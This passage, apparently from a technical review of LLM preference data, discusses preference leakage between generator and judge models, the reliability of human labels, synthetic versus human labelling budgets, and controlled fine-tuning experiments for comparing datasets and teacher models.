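Li and colleagues use the term "preference leakage" for the part of this problem that links generator and judge. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of the Mistral-7B base model and of Qwen-2.5-14B on each set of answers. The three generators judged the trained models, or students, against each other on AlpacaEval 2 and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions.

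Let WR(*i*, *j*) be the win rate that judge *j* gives to the student of generator *i*. The preference leakage score for two generators is

$$\text{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{WR}(i,i) - \text{AVG}(i,j)}{\text{AVG}(i,j)} + \frac{\text{WR}(j,j) - \text{AVG}(j,i)}{\text{AVG}(j,i)}\right)$$

where AVG(*i*, *j*) is the average of the two judges' win rates for student *i*. If each judge gives its own student 62% and the other student 38%, each student averages 50% and the score is 24%. Both judges see the same answers, so a better student does not by itself raise the score.

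Averaged over the two benchmarks, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. For Llama and Gemini it was 16.4% and 21.9%, and for GPT-4o and Llama it was close to zero with both. The score measures only disagreement between two judges, so this last result does not prove that GPT-4o and Llama are fair. If they reward the same style, both may favour both students over an outside model, and the score would still be zero.

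The researchers then varied how closely the judge was related to the generator, using the Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini families:

| Relation between generator and judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers, same instructions | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers, new instructions | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
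| Same family and series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

In the second and third rows, a model trained on output from GPT-4o or Gemini generated the training data for a new student, and the bias hardly weakened. This is the most worrying result for open models, because an open generator may have learned from a proprietary model that the builder later uses as a judge. In the last two rows, the judges were other models from the same companies, either in the same series (such as GPT-4 Turbo) or in a different one (such as GPT-3.5 Turbo). The score for different series may be low partly because the older judges were worse at distinguishing between answers.

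Leakage rose with the share of the generator's answers in the training data, and there was no threshold below which the share was safe. Leakage was 5.2% after DPO and 23.6% after SFT. But the generators wrote the responses used for SFT, whereas for DPO they only labelled pairs of existing responses, so the difference may come from who wrote the text as much as from the training method.

The judges did not seem able to recognise their own students' answers. When asked to pick out its own student's answer from a pair, GPT-4o was right 52% of the time, and the other two judges did worse. A small classifier trained on the students' answers identified the right student 82% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. So the answers carry a recognisable style that can affect a judge's verdict even if the judge cannot identify its source. The bias was smallest on questions with definite answers,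 such as mathematics, and larger on writing and programming.

To test remedies, the team took human-labelled pairs in which one response came from a student of GPT-4, such as Vicuna or Alpaca, and had GPT-4 judge them. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured the student than wrongly favoured its opponent. Without any remedy, the gap was 17.8 points. Telling the judge to be fair made little difference (18.3), as did paraphrasing the answers (18.7), although rewriting had helped in the earlier experiment. Having the judge reason before its verdict reduced the gap to 15.6. Adjusting the scores with a separate calibration set worked best, reducing it to 7.3, but a builder needs such a set for each judge and kind of data.

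The simplest precaution is to use a different model family for each job. Banerjee and colleagues used Tülu 3, Qwen and gpt-oss-20b, but the separation was incomplete because Tülu 3 was trained partly on text from GPT-4o, which, like gpt-oss-20b, comes from OpenAI. Few developers document the full ancestry of their models, so a builder should also grade the final model on tests that need no judge.

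### Training on one source or several

Drawing data from several generators might weaken such ties. Schaffelder and Gatt tested whether this makes the trained model a less biased judge. They had models in three size groups answer the questions in the human-written Dolly dataset. In each group, one version of the dataset had answers only from a Llama 3.1 model, and another had answers from four models, including Llama. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and 70B on these versions and on the original human answers.

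The fine-tuned models then compared summaries of 100 news articles, with each pair shown in both orders. Each preference is a number from 0 to 1. The self-preference score is the average preference for summaries by the original Llama model minus the average for all other summaries.

| Fine-tuning data | 8B judge, small generators | 70B judge, small generators | 70B judge, medium generators | 70B judge, large generators |
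|---|---|---|---|---|
| One source | 0.193 | 0.122 | 0.179 | 0.149 |
| Several sources | 0.159 | 0.115 | 0.126 | 0.122 |

Before this fine-tuning, the scores were 0.258 for the 8B judge and 0.238 for the 70B judge. After fine-tuning on human answers, they were −0.013 and 0.060. Several sources gave a lower score than one source in all four comparisons, but by only 0.007 to 0.053.

Lower self-preference scores may not mean fairer judging. The study does not control for the quality of the summaries, so some of the original preference for Llama's summaries may have been deserved. The summaries also came from the original Llama models, and a fine-tuned judge no longer writes exactly like its original. Self-preference fell from 0.258 to 0.193 even in the 8B model trained only on answers from its own original version, which suggests that fine-tuning changes a judge's preferences whatever the source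 of the training answers.

The result for human data could also mean that the judge was choosing at random. After training on human answers, the 8B judge picked every model's summaries, and the human ones, almost exactly half the time. A judge that chooses at random shows no self-preference, but it also can't tell good summaries from bad ones. To separate the two explanations, researchers would also need to measure the fine-tuned judges' accuracy on summaries of known quality.

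## Human preference labels and what they add in training

Researchers usually test model judges against human labels, which they treat as correct. But a human label can be a trained annotator's considered choice, a crowdworker's quick pick or a tally of upvotes, and these differ greatly in reliability.

### Where human labels come from

For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), Nvidia collected labels for about 40,000 pairs of model-written responses. More than 6,400 paid annotators took part. Three to five of them judged each pair independently, on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), and justified each choice in a sentence or two. They could search the web but could not use language models.

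The team then dropped every pair for which any annotator had rejected both responses. For each remaining pair, it kept the three ratings closest to each other, and dropped the pair if those three differed by more than two points. Suppose five people give 2, 2, 1, −1 and −3. The team keeps the three positive ratings and labels the pair 2, although two of the five people preferred the other response. This filtering also inflates the dataset's reported agreement, a weighted kappa of 0.89, as the team partly acknowledges.

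Crowdworkers labelled Anthropic's 2022 Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH) by choosing the more helpful and honest of two assistant replies or, in a separate part of the dataset, the safer one. Wang and colleagues criticise its simple prompts, weak models and limited quality control. Banerjee and colleagues cite 63% agreement between annotators on the helpfulness data. If annotators make errors independently, as in the earlier MT-Bench calculation, a single label matches the majority view about three quarters of the time. A majority vote of three such annotators would match it 85% of the time, and a vote of five 90%. This is a good reason to collect repeated labels, as HelpSteer3 does, although voting does not correct a bias that the annotators share.

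Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to questions they typed themselves, so they know what each question was for, whereas a hired annotator has to guess. But voters follow no guidelines, don't have to check facts, and aren't a sample of any particular population. They are also swayed by length and formatting.

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) contains 385,000 preferences inferred from Reddit scores, not collected by asking people to compare two responses. One comment counts as better than another on the same post if it is newer but has a higher score. It must be newer because older comments have had longer to collect votes. However, a score also reflects visibility, humour and the norms of the community, as Banerjee and colleagues point out, so a good joke can outscore a correct answer.

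### Confident answers and missed mistakes

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied crowdworkers' shared bias towards trusting a confident tone. They first examined what an overall quality score reflects. One group of crowdworkers rated 900 responses from 1 to 5 by their own criteria, and another group marked which of ten kinds of error each response contained. Refusing to answer lowered a response's score the most. Factual errors and misstatements of the request lowered it much less.

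The crowdworkers' general impressions of a response also affected how they marked errors. Some responses in the experiment answered a different prompt from the one shown. The crowdworkers marked these as less factual, although they had been told to judge facts regardless of the prompt.

In the main experiment, the researchers had models answer the same kinds of prompt under a hidden instruction to sound cautious or authoritative, or to use simple or complex language. Crowdworkers marked the errors, and the researchers carefully checked a subset. The table gives the share of responses, excluding refusals, in which each group found a factual error.

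| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The researchers found more errors in the authoritative responses than in either of the other two tones, while the crowdworkers found fewer. The researchers checked only about 60 responses for each instruction, so the differences within their column could be due to chance, but the two columns differ widely in almost every row.

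The crowdworkers were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 for each pair of responses they checked, at a median rate of more than £13 an hour, so they typically spent under three minutes on a pair. That is barely enough time to read two responses and consider each kind of error, let alone search for sources.

Assertive responses also got higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Tone may not have caused the higher scores, since better answers may simply sound more confident. But together with the missed errors, the correlation suggests that crowdworkers will sometimes choose a confident mistake over a hesitant correct answer, and DPO would then train the model to prefer the mistake. Hosking and colleagues offer some early evidence of this effect. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than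 Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of rated quality, but the two models differ in too many other ways for this to be strong evidence.

### The same pairs with different labels

The cleanest way to measure what human labels add is to keep the same responses and change only the labeller. Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google did this in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which compares reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with RLAIF, where a model's labels replace the human ones. They had the large version of PaLM 2 relabel existing human-labelled pairs, including those in HH. They then trained one reward model on each set of labels and used each to train the smallest version of PaLM 2. People compared the resulting models' responses with those of the model before reinforcement learning.

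| Measure, judged by people | Model labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: win rate against the starting model | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful dialogue: win rate against the starting model | 63% | 64% |
| Harmless dialogue: share of responses rated harmless | 88% | 76% |

The starting model's harmless rate was 64%. Neither difference in win rate is statistically significant, and people preferred the two trained models equally often in direct comparisons. Part of the improvement on summaries came from length. After correcting for length, the win rates fell to 59% and 61%, but were still similar.

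The equal results are surprising because the reward model trained on human labels was better at predicting people's choices. On held-out human labels, it was right 79.3% of the time for summaries and 76.0% for helpful dialogue, compared with 74.2% and 67.8% for the one trained on model labels. The human labels therefore contained information that the model labels lacked, but that information made no measurable difference to the final model.

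The quality of the model labeller still mattered. A better prompt raised PaLM 2's agreement with human labels on summaries from 76.1% to 78.0%. People preferred summaries from the model trained with the better prompt's labels 59% of the time over those from the model trained with the simpler prompt's labels. This comparison covered only two models, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The 78.0% was also measured on pairs where the human annotator was very sure, so it is higher than it would be on the whole dataset.

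Lee and colleagues estimated that a label costs $0.06 from a model and $0.67 from a person. Training on both kinds together did no better than training on human labels alone. The models in the experiment are now outdated, but few later studies have varied only the labels.

### What a fixed budget buys

Lee and colleagues compared equal numbers of labels. Banerjee and colleagues compared equal amounts of money. They put a human-labelled pair at $1.30 and a synthetic one at 1.02 cents for helpfulness and 1.94 cents for summarisation, so the same budget buys very different amounts of data:

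| Budget | Human pairs | Synthetic helpfulness pairs | Synthetic summarisation pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | about 9,800 | about 5,200 |
| $400 | 307 | about 39,200 | about 20,600 |
| $1,000 | 769 | about 98,000 | about 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | not tested |

They also tested budgets of $200 and $300. At each budget they trained three base models, Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with SFT on the chosen responses and then DPO on the pairs. They ran every configuration twice, with different samples of data. HelpSteer3's general section was the main source of human helpfulness labels. For summarisation they used OpenAI's TL;DR dataset, in which annotators compared summaries of Reddit posts.

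Synthetic data led or tied at every budget the two sources shared. On helpfulness, most of its benefit came within the first few hundred dollars. After that, the win rate levelled off for Llama and Qwen but dropped for Olmo, from 87.6% to 79.4% at $1,000. The larger dataset also made Olmo stop mid-sentence in 17.5% of its responses, up from 5.5%. Banerjee and colleagues suggest watching for unfinished endings as an easily measured warning sign, although the measure fails for models trained on TL;DR because many of the human summaries there lack a final full stop.

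The models trained on HelpSteer3 stayed close to the untrained baseline at budgets up to $1,000. At $13,000, they passed the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo. On summarisation, models trained on human data never matched those trained on synthetic data. Llama's best win rate was 59% with human data and 72% with synthetic data.

Qwen could already summarise fairly well without any fine-tuning, and a little human data made it worse. Its win rate fell from 41% to 20% with 230 human pairs, and it took about 6,000 pairs to return to 41%. With 12,000 pairs, which would cost $15,600, it reached 53%, still below what synthetic data achieved for a few hundred dollars.

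SHP did worst, leaving the model below the untrained baseline in all three model families. This happened even though the team had limited SHP to four question-and-answer forums, taken one pair per post and kept only pairs in which one comment's score was more than twice the other's. Lee and colleagues had also tried SHP in 2023 and found no meaningful improvement from either human or model labels once they corrected for length. If changing the labels doesn't help, the comments themselves are probably part of the problem. SFT on Reddit comments teaches a model to write like a forum user, and a judge looking for a good assistant will mark that down.

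### How far the result can be trusted

The price of a human label matters little, though it is the most obvious weakness. Banerjee and colleagues took the $1.30 from a 2022 red-teaming project that spent at least $60,000 on 39,000 to 45,000 samples. Its crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers from a model, which is a different job from comparing two responses. Hosking and colleagues paid £0.30 for an overall rating of each response in a pair, and Lee and colleagues estimated $0.67 per label. HelpSteer3 probably cost more than $1.30 per pair, since several people judged each one and wrote down their reasons. All of these figures are well above 10 cents, the price at which $1,000 would buy the 10,000 human pairs that did well on helpfulness.

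The training settings are a bigger problem at the low end. All the runs made two passes over the data and updated the model after every 16 examples. With 76 human pairs, each stage had about ten updates, compared with about 1,200 for the $100 synthetic helpfulness set. Ten updates at an ordinary learning rate barely change a model. Someone with only 76 good pairs would make more passes or raise the learning rate, so the left end of the human curve is weak evidence of how useful those labels are. Banerjee and colleagues also call these datasets too small to train on meaningfully.

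The comparison also changes much more than the labeller. Models wrote both responses in every HelpSteer3 pair, and people only chose between them. Those 17 models were popular in August 2024, and some have only about 2 billion parameters. The synthetic conversations came from Tülu 3's SFT model. Because the study trains on the chosen responses before it uses the preferences, a difference in results may come from the text and not from who picked it. On summarisation, most of the gains from synthetic data came with the first $100, or about 5,200 pairs, and 10,000 human pairs did not match the synthetic data's peak, so its advantage there does not seem to be only a matter of price.

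The test also resembled the synthetic data. The helpfulness prompts came from HH, and the team had modelled its synthetic conversations on HH's format and length. HelpSteer3's examples are several times longer. HH's human data should have shared this advantage because it comes from the same distribution as the test, and in the paper's results HH did better than SHP but worse than HelpSteer3. According to an appendix, however, the team used HH only for evaluation and as a template, so it is unclear how reliable that comparison is.

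A model judge, gpt-oss-20b, decided every win rate. On summarisation, its instructions overlap heavily with those given to the model that labelled the synthetic pairs. Both prompts list coverage, accuracy and coherence, and both put less weight on polished sentences and on capturing the writer's tone. The people who labelled TL;DR never saw these prompts. The synthetic data therefore had an advantage, because its labels were made to nearly the same standard as the test. Length bias, however, is unlikely to explain the win rates, because models trained on synthetic data gave much shorter answers than those trained on human data. On helpfulness, answers averaged 82 tokens for synthetic data and 288 for HelpSteer3.

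*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) used GPT-5-nano to check a sample of synthetic pairs, each made up of a response written by a Llama model and the dataset's original reference. GPT-5-nano preferred the Llama response in 96.5% of cases. The paper treats this as confirmation that the synthetic responses are better. They may well be, but a judge biased toward the style of language models would give the same result. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by having people rate the trained models.

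On the other hand, the small generator may have limited the synthetic data. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote all the synthetic text, and much stronger open models are now available. With a better generator, synthetic data might not level off so early, and human data might need more than $13,000 to catch up. Alternatively, the $13,000 could be better spent on having people label pairs from the stronger model. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to have people relabel the synthetic pairs and then train on both versions, as Lee and colleagues did with the older data.

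For a builder with $1,000 and no preference data, synthetic pairs are the better purchase. However, the study does not show that a model's choice between two given responses is more useful than a person's.

### Mixing labels and targeting them

Banerjee and colleagues tested mixtures of human and synthetic preference data on a $13,000 budget, spending between 95% and 99% of it on human data. Synthetic pairs are so cheap that even the 99% split contains about 1.3 synthetic helpfulness pairs for every human one. In nearly every case the mixture did worse than the better source alone, and sometimes worse than both. Llama's win rate on summarisation was between 52% and 56% with the mixtures, compared with 59% for human data alone and 72% for synthetic data alone.

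This is odd, since the mixtures contained at least 95% of the human pairs in the human-only run. Adding data of a different style apparently did harm. The team suggests that each source diluted the other. But these were random blends in a single training run, and the team did not select the pairs that most needed human labels.

*RLTHF* (2025) selects which response pairs people label. A language model first labels every pair, and the method trains a reward model on those labels. The distribution of rewards indicates which pairs the language model probably got wrong or were hard for it, and people label only those, over several rounds. The paper reports that this matches the quality of full human annotation with a fraction of the work.

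An invented example shows why it could. Suppose a model judge labels 10,000 pairs and is right on 85% of them. On the 2,000 pairs it finds hardest it is right only 60% of the time, and on the rest 91%. If people are right on 90% of any pairs they see, the results are:

| Who labels what | Labels right |
|---|---|
| Model labels everything | 85% |
| People label 2,000 random pairs | 86% |
| People label the 2,000 hardest pairs | 91% |

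The benefit shrinks if people find the same pairs hard. If human accuracy on those pairs is 75%, overall accuracy is 88%. Targeting based on the judge's uncertainty also misses its confident mistakes, such as a consistent preference for long answers, unless something else flags them.

For a consistent bias, people can label a random sample and the builder can correct for the difference. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a method of this kind from causal inference to train image generators. The simplest version of the idea adjusts the average loss:

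$$\hat{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i^{\text{model}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(\ell_j^{\text{human}} - \ell_j^{\text{model}}\big)$$

The first term is the average loss on all *N* pairs with the model's labels. The second is the average change in loss when human labels replace the model's on the *n* pairs that people have also labelled. If the first average is 0.40, and the loss on the shared pairs is 0.55 with human labels and 0.42 with the model's, the corrected estimate is 0.40 + (0.55 − 0.42) = 0.53. The paper reports results competitive with DPO on human labels alone, with the largest gains where the synthetic labels were furthest from people's preferences. The method was not tested on text, but the reasoning should carry over. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (2026)*, a statistical review, describes other recent work with theoretical guarantees for combining many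 biased model labels with a few good human ones.

The correction needs a random sample of pairs, or at least a known probability of selecting each pair, whereas targeting selects unusual pairs. A builder who wants both has to set aside some of the human labeling budget for random pairs.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, use human labels in yet another way, as worked examples for the model that labels the rest. They started with public preference data and had people check a small part of it. They trained a reward model, found the human-checked pairs that it got wrong or was unsure about, and looked for similar pairs in the unchecked pool. For each checked pair, the number *k* of similar pairs depends on the probability *p* that the reward model gives to the human choice:

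$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8\,(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

For each pair that the reward model gets wrong, the team adds eight new pairs. It adds four for a pair with *p* = 0.6 and one for a pair with *p* = 0.95. Several language models then label the new pairs, guided by similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt. After eight rounds the team had about a million pairs, and it then filtered tens of millions more without further human work.

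In a test on the first round, filtering with language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by only 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3 points over the starting reward model. The score was 0.9 points higher when the language models were shown similar human-labelled pairs than when they labelled without guidance. These benchmarks test reward models, and a language model trained with those reward models might not improve by as much.

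In a second test, human labels helped more when annotators had more support. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels added 0.4 points. When they also had a language model's notes on the task and on what a good answer needed, the gain was 1.1 points. The full procedure, which included search engines, code execution and advice from leading language models, added 3.2 points. The three groups of pairs could differ by up to 0.6 points regardless of how they were labelled, so unaided human labels may have added nothing. The annotators made the final decision, but language models helped produce the best labels in this study.

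### What only people can supply

Human labels are most clearly justified for questions of taste, because a person's preference cannot be wrong in the way that a sum can. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on human labels predicted human choices on summaries and helpful dialogue 5 to 8 points better than those trained on model labels, so model labellers do miss something. But raters did not prefer the final models trained with human labels over those trained with model labels, and most datasets record taste poorly anyway. HelpSteer3 discards pairs on which people strongly disagree, partly because Wang and colleagues consider them too subjective, though these pairs would reveal the most about how tastes differ. Dataset builders who want to capture those differences should keep each annotator's verdict instead of only the average.

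People should also know the norms and speech of their own region better than a model trained mostly on English does. HelpSteer3 includes about 8,000 pairs in 13 languages other than English, labelled by fluent speakers. RM-Bench tests reward models on chat, safety, mathematics and code. A reward model trained only on these non-English pairs scored 82.4% on it, while one trained on the English sections scored 79.9%.

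That result doesn't show that the labels captured local norms. The multilingual reward model did better mainly because it was less likely to score a long wrong answer above a correct one. When the correct answer was short, its accuracy fell from 84.7% with a short wrong answer to 78.3% with a long one, while the English reward model's fell from 84.6% to 59.8%. Annotators on the English sections mostly gave firm verdicts, while those on the multilingual section mostly gave near-ties. The two groups worked for different companies, so this difference may reflect the companies' training as much as language or culture. None of these studies tests whether local annotators make a model better at local customs, so that benefit is plausible but unproven.

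The ranking of the two reward models reversed when the team used them for reinforcement learning on Llama-3.3-70B. Training raised the Arena-Hard score from 62.4 to 87.0 with the English reward model and to 69.8 with the multilingual one. A model judge produces these scores, so the English reward model's tendency to score long answers higher could have helped.

Specialists are the third group that builders pay to label data. HelpSteer3 required labelers to have a relevant degree for its science and mathematics section and software work experience for its code section. Wang and colleagues say they know of no evidence comparing language models playing specialists with real specialists, but they note that leading AI companies were still hiring specialists to label data.

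Reward models trained on preference pairs from a single field gave mixed results. One trained on 4,918 science and mathematics pairs scored 78.4% on RM-Bench, slightly above the 77.1% for a model trained on nearly four times as many general pairs, which suggests that each science or mathematics label added more. But a model trained only on code pairs got 54.8% of JudgeBench's coding questions right, compared with 59.5% for the model trained on general pairs. This is probably because the programmers who labeled the code pairs followed guidelines that covered comments and coding style as well as correctness, while JudgeBench counts only correctness. Their labels may still suit someone who has to maintain the code.

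The argument for using specialist annotators has weakened for answers that can be checked. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 picked the correct response on JudgeBench about 96% of the time, compared with 73.7% for the best conventional reward model trained on HelpSteer3. Specialists are still needed to decide what a good answer requires when there is no answer key, such as how much risk a doctor should explain to a worried patient. They also need time to do this properly, because Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed most factual errors even when they could use a search engine.

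## Fine-tuning a model to test a dataset

The most direct way to measure a dataset's usefulness for training is to fine-tune a model on it and test that model, which doesn't require anyone to grade the examples. But the result also depends on the base model, the training settings and the tests, so comparing two datasets this way can easily be misleading.

### The controlled experiment

To compare two datasets, a builder starts both runs from the same base model θ<sub>0</sub>, uses the same training settings *h* and the same amount of data *B*, and gives both models the same tests *T*:

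$$S(D) = T\big(\text{Train}(\theta_0, D_B, h)\big), \qquad \text{effect} = S(D_1) - S(D_2)$$

Here *D<sub>B</sub>* is a sample of size *B* from dataset *D*. Only the data changes, so a difference in scores should come from the data.

The right baseline depends on the decision. Suppose a base model scores 50, rises to 56 after training on a builder's existing data, and reaches 57 when the builder adds a new dataset. The new dataset improves this builder's score by one point, although a comparison with the base model would show a gain of seven.

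Scores also vary by chance, because a random seed decides which examples enter the sample and in what order the model sees them. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model four times, each time on a different 80,000 of the same 100,000 examples. Its average on two chat benchmarks ranged from 12.5 to 13.4, with a standard deviation of 0.375. If *s* is that standard deviation and each dataset gets *n* runs, the standard error of the difference between two datasets is

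$$s\sqrt{2/n}$$

With one run per dataset, the standard error of the difference between two datasets' scores is 0.53 points, so a gap of less than about one point could be chance. Four runs per dataset reduce the standard error to 0.27. Any two of the samples share about 80% of their examples, so completely separate samples would probably vary more.

Repeating the training does not reduce the error that comes from using a short test. A score of 40% on 500 questions has a standard error of 2.2 points. The error in a comparison of two models is usually smaller, because both answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong.

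### Amount of data, settings and leaked questions

"The same amount of data" can mean the same number of examples or the same number of tokens. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape...*, took 1,000 examples from each of ten datasets. The UltraChat examples averaged 397 words, about 18 times as many as the 22-word average for examples from one part of FLAN, a collection of older language tasks. Matching the amount of text in the UltraChat sample would take about 18,000 of these FLAN examples, and at the same batch size the model would then get 18 times as many updates. Since neither comparison is neutral, a builder who pays for each example should probably compare equal numbers of examples, and one who is short of computing time should compare equal numbers of tokens.

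Using identical training settings can also favour one dataset. Suppose a model trained on dataset A scores 52 at a low learning rate and 49 at a high one, while the same model trained on dataset B scores 50 and 53. A scores higher if both use the low rate, but B scores higher if both use the high rate or if each uses its best rate. Harada and colleagues tried 96 combinations of settings before their main experiment, but only on Llama 3 8B. If the settings chosen this way suit another model badly, that model will seem to gain little from any dataset. The builder should choose settings on separate validation questions, because picking the highest of many test scores inflates the result.

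Leaked test questions raise a score without making the model more capable. If 10% of the questions are in the training data, and the model gets 95% of those right instead of 40%, its score rises by 5.5 points. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) removed every prompt from a human evaluation whose wording overlapped with a training example beyond a set limit. Such filters can miss paraphrases and translations. Synthetic data carries an extra risk because a generator that has memorised a benchmark may write close copies of its questions without anyone asking for them.

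### Ten models and ten datasets

Harada and colleagues ran the largest controlled experiment of this kind. They took twelve base models from English, Chinese and Japanese projects, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and fine-tuned them on English data only. They report results for ten of the models on twelve benchmarks.

Some effects appeared across most models. Mathematics data raised mathematics scores, and Alpaca and UltraChat helped on many tests. FLAN lowered most scores but raised those on Natural Questions, a test made of factual questions from real people. FLAN includes that test's training questions. LIMA, a set of about 1,000 examples that researchers carefully picked or wrote, brought smaller gains than Alpaca, which a language model wrote. However, the team used a cleaned version of Alpaca with many faulty examples removed.

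Other effects depended on the model. Some models improved with almost every dataset and others with hardly any. Models from the same family reacted similarly, including versions of Llama 3 trained further on Chinese or Japanese text.

Harada and colleagues then examined which test scores rose and fell together on each model, and which datasets had similar effects. The relationships between tests were fairly stable from model to model, but those between datasets varied significantly more. A builder can expect two mathematics tests to move together on a new model, but two datasets that are interchangeable for one model may not be for another. Some of this variation may be noise, since each combination seems to rest on a single sample of 1,000 examples. Five underlying patterns explain over 90% of the variation in the results, so the models also had much in common.

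The best predictor of a dataset's effect was its perplexity under the base model. On many tests and models, datasets with lower perplexity brought larger gains. Similarity in meaning between a dataset and a test had a correlation of only 0.11 with the gain, which could be chance. The perplexity result agrees with GRAPE, which picks the response to which the base model assigns the highest probability, although GRAPE compares answers to one question and this study compares whole datasets.

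Low perplexity may not be what causes the gains, because the ten datasets also differ in subject, length and style. A one-word factual answer is usually harder to predict than the average word of a long explanation, so FLAN's short answers could explain both its high perplexity and its poor results. But length alone predicted gains only modestly, so it is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Stronger models as teachers

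Dataset builders often generate responses with the strongest model they can afford. Xu and colleagues, who created Magpie, tested this practice by having 19 open models, the teachers, answer the same 100,000 Magpie instructions. They then trained five base models, the students, on each set of answers. The table compares three pairs of teachers and includes a sixth student, which the team trained on fewer sets. Each score is the average of a student's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and its win rate on Arena-Hard.

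| Student | Qwen2 7B | Qwen2 72B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 3.4 | 2.3 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.1 | 4.4 | 10.9 | 11.5 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 11.2 | 8.6 | 16.6 | 14.9 | 11.4 | 10.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.5 | 4.2 | 10.8 | 9.1 | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B | 6.9 | 6.6 | 13.6 | 12.1 | 7.1 | 7.7 |
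| Llama-3.1-8B | – | – | 24.6 | 25.2 | 18.0 | 16.0 |

Neither larger nor smaller models are reliably better teachers. The smaller Qwen2 model was the better teacher for all five students that learned from it. The ranking of the Gemma teachers depends on the student, and several of the differences between Llama teachers are small enough to be chance. In the newer Qwen2.5 family, the largest model was the best teacher for every student except Qwen2.5-3B, which learned most from its own instruction-tuned version.

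Xu and colleagues compare the problem to giving a university textbook to primary school pupils. To test this explanation, they divided each teacher's average reward *r* by a penalty that grows with the base model's average loss *L* on the teacher's answers:

$$\text{CAR} = \frac{r}{1 + \beta L}$$

With β at 3, this score's ranking of the teachers had an average correlation of 0.889 with the ranking from fine-tuning, compared with 0.871 for the reward alone. Adding the student's familiarity with the answers therefore helped very little, and most of the difference between teachers must have another cause.

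One possible explanation is the judge, since GPT models decided every win rate. In a separate comparison, the 4-billion-parameter student scored 5.7 when trained on answers from GPT-4 and 14.9 when trained on answers from Gemma 2 9B. Xu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's answers were too short to score well with the judge. They did not test mathematics or complex reasoning, where a stronger teacher's correct answers might matter more than its style.

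Even so, the choice of teacher matters. The 4-billion-parameter student scored 1.5 with the worst teacher and 15.0 with the best. When the team instead sampled five answers from a single teacher, the student scored 13.9 when trained on the highest-reward answers and 12.0 when trained on the lowest-reward ones. A builder with a limited budget should probably try several teachers before spending much on picking the best answers from one.

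### When more synthetic data lowers the score

In the data-construction part of DataPrep-Bench, Liang and colleagues tested twelve ways of turning long documents into question-and-answer pairs. Three were simple prompts to a language model, two were pipelines built with a tool called DataFlow, and seven were agents that worked through the documents in steps. All twelve started from the same textbooks and other source texts. They mixed each dataset with the 15,000 human-written examples in Dolly, fine-tuned two base models on each mixture, and compared the fine-tuned models with models trained on Dolly alone.

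| Subject | Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly only | With synthetic data | Methods that helped | Qwen2.5-7B, Dolly only | With synthetic data | Methods that helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 11.7 | 5.8–11.0 | 0 of 12 | 23.6 | 17.8–25.5 | 5 of 12 |
| Science | 13.2 | 3.1–9.3 | 0 of 12 | 27.9 | 19.8–26.8 | 0 of 12 |
| General knowledge | 67.1 | 47.4–52.9 | 0 of 12 | 77.7 | 75.9–78.2 | 5 of 12 |
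| Finance | 15.1 | 27.4–36.5 | 12 of 12 | 57.8 | 41.9–64.8 | 2 of 12 |
| Law | 69.5 | 69.8–76.4 | 12 of 12 | 74.5 | 56.5–77.2 | 7 of 12 |
| Medicine | 20.4 | 29.9–36.1 | 12 of 12 | 36.3 | 29.1–43.8 | 3 of 12 |

On Llama, whether scores rose or fell depended on the subject, regardless of the method. Finance scores rose by up to 21.4 points, using one of the DataFlow pipelines. The paper's text attributes the largest gain to its own agent, but that agent added 19.1 points.

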